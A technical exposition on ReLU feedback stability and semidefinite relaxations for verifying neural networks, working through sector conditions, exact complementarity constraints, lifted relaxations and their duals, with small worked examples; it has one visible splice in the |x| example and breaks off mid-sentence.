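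Suppose instead that the gain is 0 whenever the mass moves away from the centre and 1 whenever it moves back. The spring is then soft on the way out and stiff on the way back. Even with friction, the mass's speed through the centre grows by a factor of about 1.59 every half-cycle. Every pair of p and y still satisfies the sector condition, so that condition alone cannot prove the ReLU loop stable. The energy proof also uses the fact that y is a fixed function of p.

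Shevchenko and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Bifurcations of Planar Switched Linear and Homogeneous Systems*, study this kind of behaviour in systems with two state variables that switch between a finite number of modes. Each mode must be stable by itself, because the system may stay in one mode forever. Stability of each mode is not sufficient, and they derive the exact conditions by following the worst possible switching.

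### When the confusion is harmless

For some loops the constant gains give the right answer about the ReLU. The simplest has one state and one neuron in continuous time:

ṡ = as + b·ReLU(s).

A solution keeps its sign, and it changes at the rate a + b if it starts positive and at the rate a if it starts negative. The loop is therefore stable exactly when a and a + b are both negative, which means it is stable with a linear gain of 0 and with a linear gain of 1. Every other gain in the sector gives a rate between these two, so if a sector proof fails here because some gain makes the loop unstable, the ReLU loop is unstable too.

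This argument depends on continuous time, which prevents the state from jumping over zero. The discrete loop s(n+1) = −3s(n) + 2.8·ReLU(s(n)) multiplies positive values by −0.2 and negative values by −3. The sign changes at every step, so two steps multiply the state by 0.6 and the loop is stable. If a linear gain of 0 replaced the ReLU, the state would triple in size at every step.

The same reasoning extends to continuous-time loops with one neuron and many states. Suppose the loop with gain 1 has a motion that grows along a straight line through the origin, without oscillating. On at least one half of that line, the neuron's input is never negative. If the motion starts on that half, the ReLU always acts as gain 1, so the ReLU loop grows too. The argument for gain 0 uses the half where the input is never positive. So for gains 0 and 1, a false alarm requires an oscillating instability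 that carries the input back and forth across zero, as in the mass on the spring.

Proskurnikov and colleagues show that Aizerman's conjecture holds when the matrix of the linear part is symmetric and the neuron reads the state and acts on it along the same direction. The loop's matrix is then symmetric for every constant gain, so the linear loop cannot oscillate. Squared distance from the origin also shrinks under every stable gain, so one measure of size works for all of them.

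The other well-studied case is that of positive systems, in which quantities that start non-negative remain so, such as concentrations or the levels in a set of tanks. Drummond and colleagues prove a form of Aizerman's conjecture for these systems that allows many nonlinearities at once. They write the loop as

ṡ = As + BΦ(Cs),

where s is now a vector, B and C have no negative entries, and Φ(z) lies between Σ₁z and Σ₂z, entry by entry, for every non-negative z. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ take the place of the lowest and highest gains. There are two conditions. With the lowest gain, the loop's matrix A + BΣ₁C must have no negative entries off its diagonal, which keeps the state non-negative. With the highest gain, the linear loop must be stable. Then the nonlinear loop is stable from every non-negative starting state.

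Since the state stays non-negative, Φ(Cs) is at most Σ₂Cs, so ṡ is at most (A + BΣ₂C)s. The linear loop with the highest gain is stable, so some positively weighted sum of the states shrinks under it. That sum shrinks at least as fast in the nonlinear loop, so only the highest gain needs to be checked.

A small example shows why nothing is lost for a ReLU:

ṡ₁ = −2s₁ + g·ReLU(s₂), ṡ₂ = s₁ − s₂, with g positive.

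If the starting state is non-negative, s₂ never becomes negative, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged. The ReLU loop then behaves the same as the loop with gain 1, which is stable exactly when g is below 2. For starting states with negative entries, a result of Proskurnikov and colleagues for loops with one nonlinearity gives stability under the same condition. Neither argument applies to the oscillator, because its spring pushes the velocity down when the position is positive, which produces a negative off-diagonal entry.

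The effect also appears in numerical tests. Richardson and colleagues compared seven stability criteria, three of them tailored to the ReLU, by finding the largest scaling of the nonlinearity for which each could prove the loop stable. On a positive system with five states and five ReLUs, all seven gave the same value, 2.0221, which is also the limit for linear gains.

*Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues, 2025) uses the positive case to avoid semidefinite programming. It puts one sector around the whole neural network, not around each neuron, and directly computes how large an error in the linear model the loop can tolerate. Again, only the highest gain enters the formula. For the two-state example with g = 1, the largest tolerable error is 1/3, measured by its largest row sum. Adding s₂/3 to both rates of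 change does bring that loop to the edge of instability.

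## How do the exact constraints enter a semidefinite certificate?

Like the proof that y² ≤ x², a certificate built on the exact form writes the desired property as a weighted sum of known constraints plus squares. It is longer because each neuron contributes three constraints and the limits on the network's input contribute more. Fazlyab and colleagues developed this method for networks with one hidden layer and then extended it to deeper ones.

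### One inequality for each neuron

Give the three constraints of the exact form the weights λ, ν and η, and add them:

λy(y − x) − ν(y − x) − ηy ≤ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues state in their paper on probabilistic verification that λ may be any real number because it multiplies an equation, while ν and η must be non-negative. Every such choice of weights gives a valid inequality, and the solver searches for a choice that proves the property.

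The solver works with matrices, so we need the coefficients. Turn the inequality round so that the expression is non-negative, and double it to avoid fractions. The result is 2λy(x − y) + 2ν(y − x) + 2ηy, and its matrix is:

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | λ | −ν |
| **y** | λ | −2λ | ν + η |
| **1** | −ν | ν + η | 0 |

To get the expression back, multiply each entry by the labels of its row and column, and add up the nine products. The multipliers ν and η appear only in the last row and column, because the sign constraints are linear and the label 1 supplies the linear terms. (In proofs of global stability these linear terms drop out.)

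The sector condition is the special case ν = η = 0 with λ ≥ 0. The last row and column are then zero, which leaves the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 multiplied by λ. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) starts from a sector description of this kind, with a non-negative λ for each neuron.

### Adding the input set and the property

Take a single neuron whose input lies between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that its output is at most d. The input limit becomes the quadratic constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0, with a non-negative multiplier γ. The property is y − d ≤ 0. Now add all three parts:

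γ(1 − x²) + [λy(x − y) + ν(y − x) + ηy] + (y − d).

In the S-procedure, we look for multipliers that make this sum at most zero for all real numbers x and y, including pairs that no ReLU produces. Suppose we find them. For any pair that a ReLU does produce, the part with γ and the part in square brackets are both non-negative, so the last part must be at most zero, which is the property we wanted.

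After doubling, the sum has the matrix

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | −2γ | λ | −ν |
| **y** | λ | −2λ | ν + η + 1 |
| **1** | −ν | ν + η + 1 | 2γ − 2d |

The sum is at most zero for all x and y exactly when this matrix is negative semidefinite, that is, it has no positive eigenvalues. Every unknown enters the matrix linearly, so an SDP solver can choose γ, λ, ν and η to minimise d. Here the best value is d = 1, with γ = ½, λ = 1 and ν = η = 0. The doubled sum is then −(x − y)² − (1 − y)², which is never positive, and the eigenvalues are 0, −1 and −3.

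### A whole hidden layer

For a full layer, let z be the network's input vector, x = Wz + b the inputs of the neurons and y their outputs. The property to certify is that cᵀy, a weighted sum of the outputs, is at most d. Any constant in the network's last step shifts d. For an image classifier, cᵀy is the margin of one wrong class, up to such a constant.

The neuron inequalities are written in x and y, but x is not free, since z determines it. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore substitute Wz + b for x, which turns the combined matrix for the neurons into one that acts on (z, y, 1). They call it M_mid. The network's weights enter it as known numbers. A matrix M_in describes the input set, a matrix M_out describes the property, and the certificate is a choice of multipliers for which

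M_in + M_mid + M_out has no positive eigenvalues.

The proof is the same as for a single neuron. We multiply the sum on both sides by the vector (z, y, 1) from an actual run of the network. The first two terms are non-negative and the total is at most zero, so the property holds for that run.

If each input zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the constraint for M_in is γⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0. This quadratic is used instead of the linear bounds lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ uⱼ because it supplies a zⱼ² term. With the linear bounds alone, the diagonal entry for zⱼ² would be zero. If a negative semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the whole row must be zero, since a 2 × 2 block with entries 0, a, a and b has determinant −a² and therefore a positive eigenvalue unless a = 0. That row contains the products of λ with the weights, so λ would have to be zero for every neuron with a nonzero weight on zⱼ.

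Other input sets need different constraints. An ellipsoid needs only one multiplier in any dimension. For a general polytope, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply pairs of its face inequalities together. Doing the same for a box would add about 2n² constraints for n inputs, but in their computations these did not improve the bounds.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang tested networks with 500 hidden neurons on images of 784 pixels. For a network of that size, the certificate has 784 multipliers for the pixels and 1,500 for the neurons, and the matrix has 1,285 rows.

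### The absolute value, worked in full

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. Its neurons with inputs x and −x have outputs y₁ and y₂, respectively. For x between −1 and 1, the true range of f is 0 to 1.

To prove f ≤ d, we need the following matrix to be negative semidefinite:

| | x | y₁ | y₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | −2γ | λ₁ | −λ₂ | ν₂ − ν₁ |
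| **y₁** | λ₁ | −2λ₁ | 0 | 1 + ν₁ + η₁ |
| **y₂** | −λ₂ | 0 | −2λ₂ | 1 + ν₂ + η₂ |
| **1** | ν₂ − ν₁ | 1 + ν₁ + η₁ | 1 + ν₂ + η₂ | 2γ − 2d |

No bound below d = 1 can be valid, because f(1) = 1. For d = 1 we can work out the multipliers without a solver. The certificate writes 1 − f as a sum of non-negative terms. That sum is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so every term must be zero at both points. At x = 1, y₁ = 1, so η₁y₁ = 0 gives η₁ = 0. Also, y₂ − (−x) = 1 there, so ν₂ = 0. In the same way, x = −1 gives η₂ = 0 and ν₁ = 0.

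Only γ, λ₁ and λ₂ are left. A negative semidefinite matrix that gives zero for some vector must send that vector to zero, so the matrix times (1, 1, 0, 1), the values of x, y₁, y₂ and 1 at x = 1, is the zero vector. Its four rows read −2γ + λ₁ = 0, −λ₁ + 1 = 0, −λ₂ + 1 = 0 and 1 + 2γ − 2 = 0. Hence λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and γ = ½, and the certificate is

The exact constraints enter a semidefinite certificate as multiples of quadratic expressions that equal zero. For example, let y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x) with |x| ≤ 1. The following identity proves that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1:

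1 − y₁ − y₂ = ½(1 − x²) + (xy₁ − y₁²) + (−xy₂ − y₂²) + ½(1 − y₁ − y₂)² + ½(x − y₁ + y₂)².

The second and third terms on the right are zero by complementarity, the first is nonnegative because |x| ≤ 1, and the last two are nonnegative because they are squares.

To check it, expand the two squares at the end. Together they give

½ + ½x² + y₁² + y₂² − y₁ − y₂ − xy₁ + xy₂,

and adding the other three terms cancels everything except 1 − y₁ − y₂. The eigenvalues of the matrix are 0, 0, −3 and −3.

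This proof of f ≤ 1 uses only the sector condition for each neuron and the limit on x. We have just seen that it is the only proof of this form, so the sign constraints cannot contribute.

For f ≥ 0, by contrast, the sign constraints are enough. With η₁ = η₂ = 1 and every other multiplier zero, the neurons contribute y₁ + y₂, which cancels the −y₁ − y₂ from the property. The matrix is then all zeros, which is negative semidefinite, and the proof doesn't need the limit on x.

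The best lower bound from the sector condition alone is −1. Replacing x, y₁ and y₂ with their negatives turns the certificate for f ≤ 1 into a proof that f ≥ −1. The sector terms and the input term stay the same because they have no linear part, and 1 − f becomes 1 + f. For any network without biases on an input set that is symmetric about zero, a sector proof of f ≤ d gives a sector proof of f ≥ −d in the same way. Sector proofs can therefore only give ranges that are symmetric about zero for these networks, even if the network's output is never negative.

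The multiplier ν has had nothing to do so far. It is useful when the property compares the output with the input. With ν₁ = η₂ = 1 we get

f − x = (y₁ − x) + y₂ ≥ 0,

and with ν₂ = η₁ = 1 we get f + x = y₁ + (y₂ + x) ≥ 0. So f is at least as large as both x and −x. The sector condition supplies a bound in the other direction:

x² − f² = 2(xy₁ − y₁²) + 2(−xy₂ − y₂²) + (x − y₁ + y₂)².

The right-hand side is non-negative, so |f(x)| is at most |x|. Xue and colleagues give this kind of limit on the output's size relative to the input's as an example of a property that a quadratic certificate can express directly. Together, the three certificates imply that f(x) = |x| for every x, not just between −1 and 1.

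### When a neuron needs its λ

The roles of the constraints in this example follow a general rule. If the property is linear and we use only the constraints introduced so far, the matrix entry for yᵢ² is −2λᵢ. When λᵢ is zero, the matrix can be semidefinite only if the whole row for yᵢ is zero. The last entry of that row is cᵢ + νᵢ + ηᵢ. Since νᵢ and ηᵢ are non-negative, this entry can be zero only if cᵢ is zero or negative.

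If a larger output yᵢ brings the network closer to violating the property, the certificate needs a positive λᵢ, because the sign constraints bound the output only from below. If a larger yᵢ moves the network away from a violation, the sign constraints may be enough. In a real classifier, c usually has entries of both signs, so a certificate uses both positive multipliers λᵢ and the sign constraints.

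### What the free sign of λ buys

In the setting so far, a linear property of one hidden layer, λᵢ must be non-negative, even though the equation allows either sign. This is because the diagonal entry for yᵢ² is −2λᵢ, and a negative semidefinite matrix has no positive diagonal entries. We can therefore replace the equation with the sector inequality, keep the sign constraints, and get exactly the same bounds.

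Azuma and colleagues require λ ≥ 0 in their problem, although they write the constraint as an equation. This restriction does not weaken the certificate for the single neuron they analyse in detail, but it may in a more general problem.

A negative λ uses the reverse inequality, y(y − x) ≥ 0, which is the product of the two sign constraints, y ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0. A certificate combines constraints only by weighted addition, so it can't derive this product from its factors. The exact form can therefore prove more than the sector condition combined with the sign constraints, although both allow the same pairs (x, y).

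A network with one ReLU and a direct connection from input to output shows the difference. It computes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x = |x|.

Consider the property that the output is never smaller in size than the input, f² ≥ x². With y = ReLU(x), we have

f² − x² = (2y − x)² − x² = 4y(y − x).

The equation says that this is zero, so λ = −4 proves the property in one step. Now suppose that λ has to be non-negative. We would need 4y(y − x) to equal

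λy(x − y) + ν(y − x) + ηy + γ(1 − x²)

plus a sum of squares. At x = y = 0 the left side is zero and the right side is at least γ, so γ = 0. The squares must then add up to (4 + λ)(y² − xy) minus some linear terms. Along the line y = x/2 the quadratic part is −(4 + λ)x²/4, which outweighs any linear terms for large x and makes the total negative. No sum of squares can be negative, so no certificate exists, even with both sign constraints available.

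λ could be negative here because the property f² ≥ x² contains squares and contributes a negative entry for y² to the matrix. The opposite kind of property, that the output stays inside some ellipsoid, contributes positive squares and so requires a larger λ.

Bounds on a neuron's output also loosen the limit on λ. If y lies between 0 and U, the constraint y(U − y) ≥ 0 with multiplier δ adds −2δ to the entry for y², so λ can be as low as −δ. Fazlyab and colleagues make such constraints optional. Raghunathan and colleagues use similar ones for every hidden layer of a deep network, and found that they make the resulting bounds much stronger.

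For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the outputs of all layers into one long vector and treat the whole network as one large layer. The constraint for a second-layer neuron then adds the square of that neuron's output and its products with first-layer outputs, but no squares of first-layer outputs. Depth alone therefore does not allow a negative λ for plain ReLUs. Bounds on the intermediate outputs do allow one, though it may or may not improve a given bound.

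### Inequalities for pairs of neurons

So far each neuron has had its own constraints, and the matrix has connected them. Fazlyab and colleagues add constraints that link neurons directly. Take two neurons i and j, anywhere in the network. Their input–output pairs are two points on the same ReLU graph, and the slope between any two points of that graph is from 0 to 1. Hence

(yⱼ − yᵢ)(yⱼ − yᵢ − (xⱼ − xᵢ)) ≤ 0.

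This is the sector condition for the differences, and it gets a non-negative multiplier λᵢⱼ. It excludes some combinations that the separate sector conditions allow, such as y₁ = 0 at x₁ = 1 with y₂ = ½ at x₂ = ½, where one neuron has gain 0 and the other has gain 1. It does not exclude a linear gain that all neurons share.

Xue and colleagues keep only the individual multipliers and cite a counterexample to using others. The counterexample cannot apply to the inequality above if both neurons are ReLUs, because the slope argument proves the inequality directly.

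The pair inequality also gives the free sign of λ something to do. It adds −2λᵢⱼ to the diagonal entries for both yᵢ² and yⱼ², so λᵢ and λⱼ can go as low as −λᵢⱼ. Suppose we set λᵢⱼ = 1 and λᵢ = λⱼ = −1. The squares cancel, along with the products xᵢyᵢ and xⱼyⱼ, and we are left with

yᵢ(yⱼ − xⱼ) + yⱼ(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.

This is a sum of two cross-neuron products, each multiplying a sign constraint of one neuron by a sign constraint of the other. If λ had to be non-negative, as it does for the sector condition, the xᵢyᵢ and xⱼyⱼ terms would not cancel and this inequality could not be derived.

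In the |x| network, the pair inequality turns out to be redundant. The inputs are x and −x, so it reads 2x(y₁ − y₂) − (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 0, and the left side equals

2(xy₁ − y₁²) + 2(−xy₂ − y₂²) + (y₁ + y₂)².

It therefore follows from the two sector conditions. This agrees with the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, where dropping the pairs within a layer did not make the bounds worse. Pairs across layers helped considerably. They could not include every pair in a larger network, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, and 500 neurons already form 124,750 pairs. They also found that most pairs contributed nothing, but they could not tell in advance which ones would help.

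### The same problem seen from the other side

Raghunathan and colleagues came to the same SDP from a different direction, by relaxing the search for the worst input.

With one hidden layer and no biases, the worst-case problem is to maximise cᵀy over all inputs z in the box, subject to y ≥ 0, y ≥ Wz and yᵢ² = yᵢ(Wz)ᵢ for every neuron. The objective is linear, and the difficulty lies in the products of unknowns. So collect the unknowns in a vector v = (1, z, y) and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of v. Write P[y] for the part of P that holds the outputs y, P[zyᵀ] for the part that holds the products of inputs with outputs, and so on. Each constraint is linear in these entries:

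- The sign constraints become P[y] ≥ 0 and P[y] ≥ W P[z].
- The complementarity equation becomes diag(P[yyᵀ]) = diag(W P[zyᵀ]), where diag takes the diagonal of a matrix, so there is one equation per neuron.
- The input limits become P[zⱼ²] ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ)P[zⱼ] − lⱼuⱼ.
- The entry for the product 1 · 1 equals 1.

(Raghunathan and colleagues use x for the network's input and z for the outputs of the neurons, so in their paper the equation is diag(P[zzᵀ]) = diag(W P[xzᵀ]).)

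This only renames the products, so the problem is as hard as before. The difficulty is now the requirement that P has the form vvᵀ, which means that P has no negative eigenvalues and has rank one. Keeping the eigenvalue condition and dropping the rank condition gives a convex problem, the lifted relaxation. Its maximum is at least as large as that of the original problem, and any gap between them comes from dropping the rank condition.

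The |x| network gives an example of the extra matrices. In the order 1, x, y₁, y₂, the input x = 1 gives v = (1, 1, 1, 0), and x = −1 gives v = (1, −1, 0, 1). Averaging the two matrices vvᵀ gives a matrix with P[x] = 0 and P[y₁] = P[y₂] = ½. No real input gives these values, since x = 0 makes both outputs zero. But the average, which has rank two, satisfies every constraint because both matrices do and the constraints are linear.

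An average like this is harmless because its value of cᵀy is the average of two achievable values and can't exceed the larger one. The problem is matrices that satisfy the constraints but are not averages of actual behaviour. Brown and colleagues analyse these matrices by splitting P into a sum of rank-one pieces, which may individually violate the constraints even though their sum satisfies them.

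### Why the two problems are duals

In convex optimisation, a maximisation problem has a dual, a minimisation problem with one unknown for each constraint, whose every feasible solution gives an upper bound on the original maximum. The multiplier problem is the dual of the lifted relaxation:

| In the lifted relaxation | In the multiplier problem |
|---|---|
| diag(P[yyᵀ]) = diag(W P[zyᵀ]) | λ, of either sign |
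| P[y] ≥ W P[z] | ν ≥ 0 |
| P[y] ≥ 0 | η ≥ 0 |
| Limits on P[zⱼ²] | γ ≥ 0 |
| The entry for 1 · 1 equals 1 | the bound d |
| P has no negative eigenvalues | M_in + M_mid + M_out has no positive eigenvalues |

To see why the multipliers give a bound, let M be the sum of the three matrices for some certificate, and let P be any matrix that the lifted relaxation allows. If we multiply M and P entry by entry and add the results, the total is at most zero, because M is negative semidefinite and P is positive semidefinite. This total is also twice the weighted sum from the S-procedure, with each product of variables replaced by the matching entry of P. In that weighted sum, the terms with γ, ν and η are non-negative and the terms with λ are zero, so the remaining term, cᵀP[y] − d, must be at most zero.

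A certificate for the bound d covers every matrix P that the relaxation allows, not only matrices that come from actual inputs, so no certificate of this form can prove a bound below the lifted maximum. Azuma and colleagues derive Fazlyab's problem as the dual of this relaxation and show that the smallest d equals the lifted maximum when both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. Brown and colleagues use the same distinction to sort the earlier literature, placing Raghunathan's paper on the primal side and Fazlyab's on the dual side. If two published methods give different bounds for the same network, it is usually because one of them includes further constraints, such as the pair inequalities.

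For |x|, the matrix for x = 1 reaches the value 1, and the certificate shows that no other matrix exceeds it, so the two sides are equal. The certificate also indicates where the worst inputs are, because its matrix has a two-dimensional null space spanned by the vectors for x = 1 and x = −1.

The lifted view also explains why the free sign of λ did not help for a linear property of one layer. If we replace a neuron's equation with the sector inequality, P[y²] may be smaller than P[xy], where x is the neuron's input. We can then raise P[y²] until the two are equal. Raising a diagonal entry keeps P positive semidefinite, and the objective doesn't change because P[y²] appears nowhere else in the problem. If the output is bounded, however, P[y²] also has an upper limit, and raising it enough may not be possible. The equation then excludes matrices that the inequality would allow.

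If the solution P has rank one, it contains an actual worst-case input. Otherwise, it proves nothing by itself, and only an exact solution gives the correct maximum. The multipliers, however, prove a bound even if the solver stops early, as long as the matrix inequality holds. If rounding leaves a small positive eigenvalue ε, we can keep the bound valid by adding ε/2 times the largest possible value of 1 + ‖z‖² + ‖y‖². This value is finite because the inputs are bounded.

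Adding a constraint to the lifted relaxation allows one more multiplier to be nonzero, so a certificate found with few constraints remains valid when others join. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) uses this by adding constraints step by step and stopping as soon as it can certify the image.

Further products of the sign constraints can strengthen the relaxation only if they involve more than one neuron. For a single neuron, the products are y², y(y − x) and (y − x)². The equation already fixes the second at zero, and y² is never negative in a positive semidefinite matrix. Because (y − x)² is also a square, requiring it to be nonnegative adds nothing either, as Ma and Sojoudi prove.

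## If the description is exact, why is the certificate not, and what closes the gap?

The exact form describes each ReLU without error, so a worst-case problem written with it has the right answer. But no known method solves that problem quickly in general. Brown and colleagues recall that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, while SDP solvers run in polynomial time. An SDP of moderate size therefore can't give the exact answer for every network unless P = NP.

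The lifted relaxation is no longer exact because it drops the rank-one requirement. The relaxation gap is the difference between the lifted maximum and the true maximum. With a gap of 0.5, a true worst-case margin of −0.3 becomes a bound of 0.2, which can't certify anything because it is positive.

### What lifting allows for one neuron

Take one neuron whose input lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Its lifted matrix has entries for P[x], P[y], P[x²], P[xy] and P[y²]. Because P has no negative eigenvalues, every linear expression q in x and y satisfies

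P[q]² ≤ P[q²].

A rank-one matrix would give equality. Now choose q = y − x/2. Complementarity says that P[y²] = P[xy], so

P[q²] = P[y²] − P[xy] + P[x²]/4 = P[x²]/4.

The input limit gives P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu. If we write x and y for P[x] and P[y] from here on, the two facts together give

|y − x/2| ≤ ½√((l + u)x − lu),

and hence

y ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

Some lifted matrix attains this bound for every x in the interval. The same calculation works with the sector inequality P[y²] ≤ P[xy], so the sector condition has the same upper limit. It also has a lower limit with a minus sign before the root, which the sign constraints replace with the correct one. Here are the outputs that each relaxation allows for inputs between −1 and 3, where "triangle" means the linear relaxation described earlier:

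| Input x | True output | Triangle | Lifted exact form | Lifted sector condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.866 | −0.866 to 0.866 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.618 | −0.618 to 1.618 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 to 2.25 | 2 to 2.323 | −0.323 to 2.323 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 to 3 |

For a single neuron, then, the simple triangle is tighter than the SDP, as Raghunathan and colleagues also show in a plot.

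We can see where the value 1.618 comes from by writing its matrix as the average of two rank-one matrices, one for the pair (x, y) = (−1, 0.618) and one for (3, 2.618). Neither pair is on the ReLU graph. The product y(y − x) is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, so it averages to zero and the complementarity equation holds. The second pair also violates y ≥ x, but the averages satisfy it, since the average output is 1.618 and the average input is 1.

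Part of the excess is unavoidable. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so at x = 1 every convex relaxation in x and y alone allows outputs up to 1.5. Only the last 0.118 comes from pairs that no ReLU produces.

Whether this looseness matters depends on the property. For the largest output over the interval from −1 to 3, the formula peaks at x = 3 and gives the correct value, 3. On the interval from −5 to 1, it peaks at x = ¼ and gives 1.125, although the true maximum is 1. Azuma and colleagues proved in 2025 that the one-neuron relaxation gives the exact range when the midpoint of the neuron's input interval, after adding the bias, is not negative. The formula shows that the relaxation is also exact under the weaker condition that l is at least −3u.

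### Multiplying by the input limits

Two more products remove the 0.118. Since y and u − x are both non-negative, so is y(u − x). In the same way, (y − x)(x − l) ≥ 0. Let b = y − x. Complementarity turns these products into

P[y²] ≤ u·P[y] and P[b²] ≤ −l·P[b].

Now let q = y/u − b/l. The cross term vanishes because P[yb] = 0, so P[q²] ≤ P[q]. But P[q]² ≤ P[q²], so P[q] is at most 1. Written out, this says

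y/u − (y − x)/l ≤ 1,

which is the upper edge of the triangle. With these products the SDP is at least as tight as the triangle for every neuron whose input interval contains zero.

The interval from −5 to 1 needs only the first product. On the ReLU graph, y(1 − x) equals y − y², so

1 − y = (1 − y)² + y(1 − x),

and both terms on the right are non-negative. This is a complete proof that the output is at most 1.

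One can also add the triangle's edge directly as a cut, as Batten and colleagues did in a 2021 verifier. Brown and colleagues find that it sometimes removes part of the lifted set and sometimes has no effect, depending on how far the solution is from rank one.

### Why the SDP still wins with several neurons

The triangle constrains each neuron separately, while the matrix P constrains them jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ each range from −1 to 1. The true maximum of the sum of the two outputs is 2.

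Each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so the triangle limits each output to half its input plus 1. The sum is then at most z₁ + 2, which gives a bound of 3. In the lifted relaxation, the formula for one neuron contains the root of P[x²], and for these two neurons

P[x₁²] + P[x₂²] = 2P[z₁²] + 2P[z₂²] ≤ 4.

The two roots therefore add up to at most 2√2, and the bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. Under the triangle relaxation, both neurons can have the worst possible spread at once. For networks with random weights, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this advantage over linear programming grows like the square root of the dimension.

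The SDP still gives 2.414 rather than 2. At its optimum, the lifted value of (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂) is about −0.207, although both factors are non-negative for real neurons. The next constraint to add is therefore a product of constraints on different neurons.

### A gap that only cross-neuron products close

The smallest clear case uses the identity

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, for x between −1 and 1.

Let y₁ and y₂ be the two outputs. We compare the largest value of y₁ − y₂ − x that a relaxation allows with the true maximum, which is zero.

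With the lifted sector condition alone, the largest excess is 1. The one-neuron calculation gives y₁ − x/2 ≤ ½ and −(y₂ + x/2) ≤ ½, so their sum is at most 1, and x = 1, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1 reach it. The lifted exact form gives y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ −x, which reduces the largest excess to ½, at x = 0.

The matrix that reaches ½ is an average of two runs:

| | x | y₁ | y₂ | y₂ + x | (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) |
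|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False run | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |

In the false run, the second neuron outputs 0 when it should output 1. This violates y₂ ≥ −x, but the relaxation allows it because it checks the constraint only on average. The complementarity equations hold in both runs, so they don't rule out the false run either. The product of the two sign constraints does, because its average, shown in the last column, is negative, and no mixture of real runs can have a negative average.

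To see that products close the gap completely, let

a = y₁, b = y₁ − x, c = y₂, d = y₂ + x.

All four are non-negative for real neurons, and ab = cd = 0. Since a − b and d − c both equal x, we have a − d = b − c. Therefore

(a − d)² = (a − d)(b − c) = ab + cd − ac − bd.

The first two terms are zero. If we add the constraints ac ≥ 0 and bd ≥ 0 on the cross-neuron products, the right-hand side is at most zero. The lifted square of a − d is then zero, so a = d, which means y₁ − y₂ = x.

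Both products are necessary. The matrix in the table satisfies ac ≥ 0 and has an excess of ½. Another matrix, whose false run has x = 1, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, satisfies bd ≥ 0 and has the same excess. The mixed products ad ≥ 0 and bc ≥ 0 cannot replace them, because both matrices satisfy those too. The pair inequality in the method of Fazlyab and colleagues supplies the sum of the mixed products, while Brown and colleagues say it supplies each one separately. The excess stays at ½ in either case.

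The corresponding certificate has an odd feature. Let t = y₁ − y₂ − x. For any ε > 0, complementarity gives

ε − t = (√ε − t/(2√ε))² + (ac + bd)/(4ε),

which proves that t is at most ε. The multiplier on the products is 1/(4ε), so a bound of 0.01 needs a multiplier of 25 and a bound of 0.0001 needs 2,500. No finite multipliers prove t ≤ 0 exactly, since the terms that vanish on every real run are purely quadratic and cannot add up to the linear expression −t. A solver that reports very large multipliers may be approaching a bound of this kind.

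### Splitting the range instead

There is another way to attack the gap, which is to restore some of what the rank condition enforced. Ma and Sojoudi trace the gap to the missing inequality P[q²] ≤ P[q]². It is not convex, so an SDP can't include it. It can include a straight-line approximation, though. If q lies between two numbers r and s, then

P[q²] ≤ (r + s)P[q] − rs.

For q = x, with r = l and s = u, this is the input limit we already have. Shorter intervals make it stronger. If we split the interval from −1 to 3 at 1, the limit for either half at x = 1 is P[x²] ≤ 1, which lowers the output bound there from 1.618 to the exact value, 1.

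Ma and Sojoudi solve the SDP, look for the direction q in which its solution violates the missing inequality most, and divide the range of values along q into pieces. The true value must lie in at least one piece. They then search for a linear inequality that holds on every piece but excludes the current solution, add it, and solve again. They prove that equal pieces give the best approximation for a given number of division points, and that the approximation becomes exact as this number goes to infinity. Brown and colleagues regard the method as a form of branch and bound, the strategy of dividing into cases that exact verifiers use. It can close the gap for any network, but there is no useful bound on the work required in the worst case.

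### An exact program that is convex

Cross-neuron products tighten the relaxation by ruling out more of the averages that include false runs. Brown and colleagues take this idea to its limit with a program whose optimum is the true worst case. Its constraints are all linear except for one convex condition on the matrix.

They use the two non-negative parts a = y and b = y − x of every neuron, and give each linear limit on the network's input a slack variable, which is the non-negative amount by which the input stays inside that limit. All of these quantities, together with the number 1, label the rows of a matrix. The program imposes:

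- every linear equation of the network, such as a − b = (weights × previous outputs) + bias
- the square of each of these equations, written in the matrix entries
- a zero in the entry for ab, for every neuron
- complete positivity of the matrix

Any symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues is a sum of terms vvᵀ, where the entries of each vector v may have either sign. The matrix is completely positive if the vectors can all be chosen without negative entries.

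The proof of exactness goes through these vectors one at a time. Let ξₖ be the entry of the k-th vector in the row labelled 1. The squares of the ξₖ add up to 1. Consider an equation that says some linear expression equals r, and let qₖ be the value of that expression on the k-th vector. The equation and its square require

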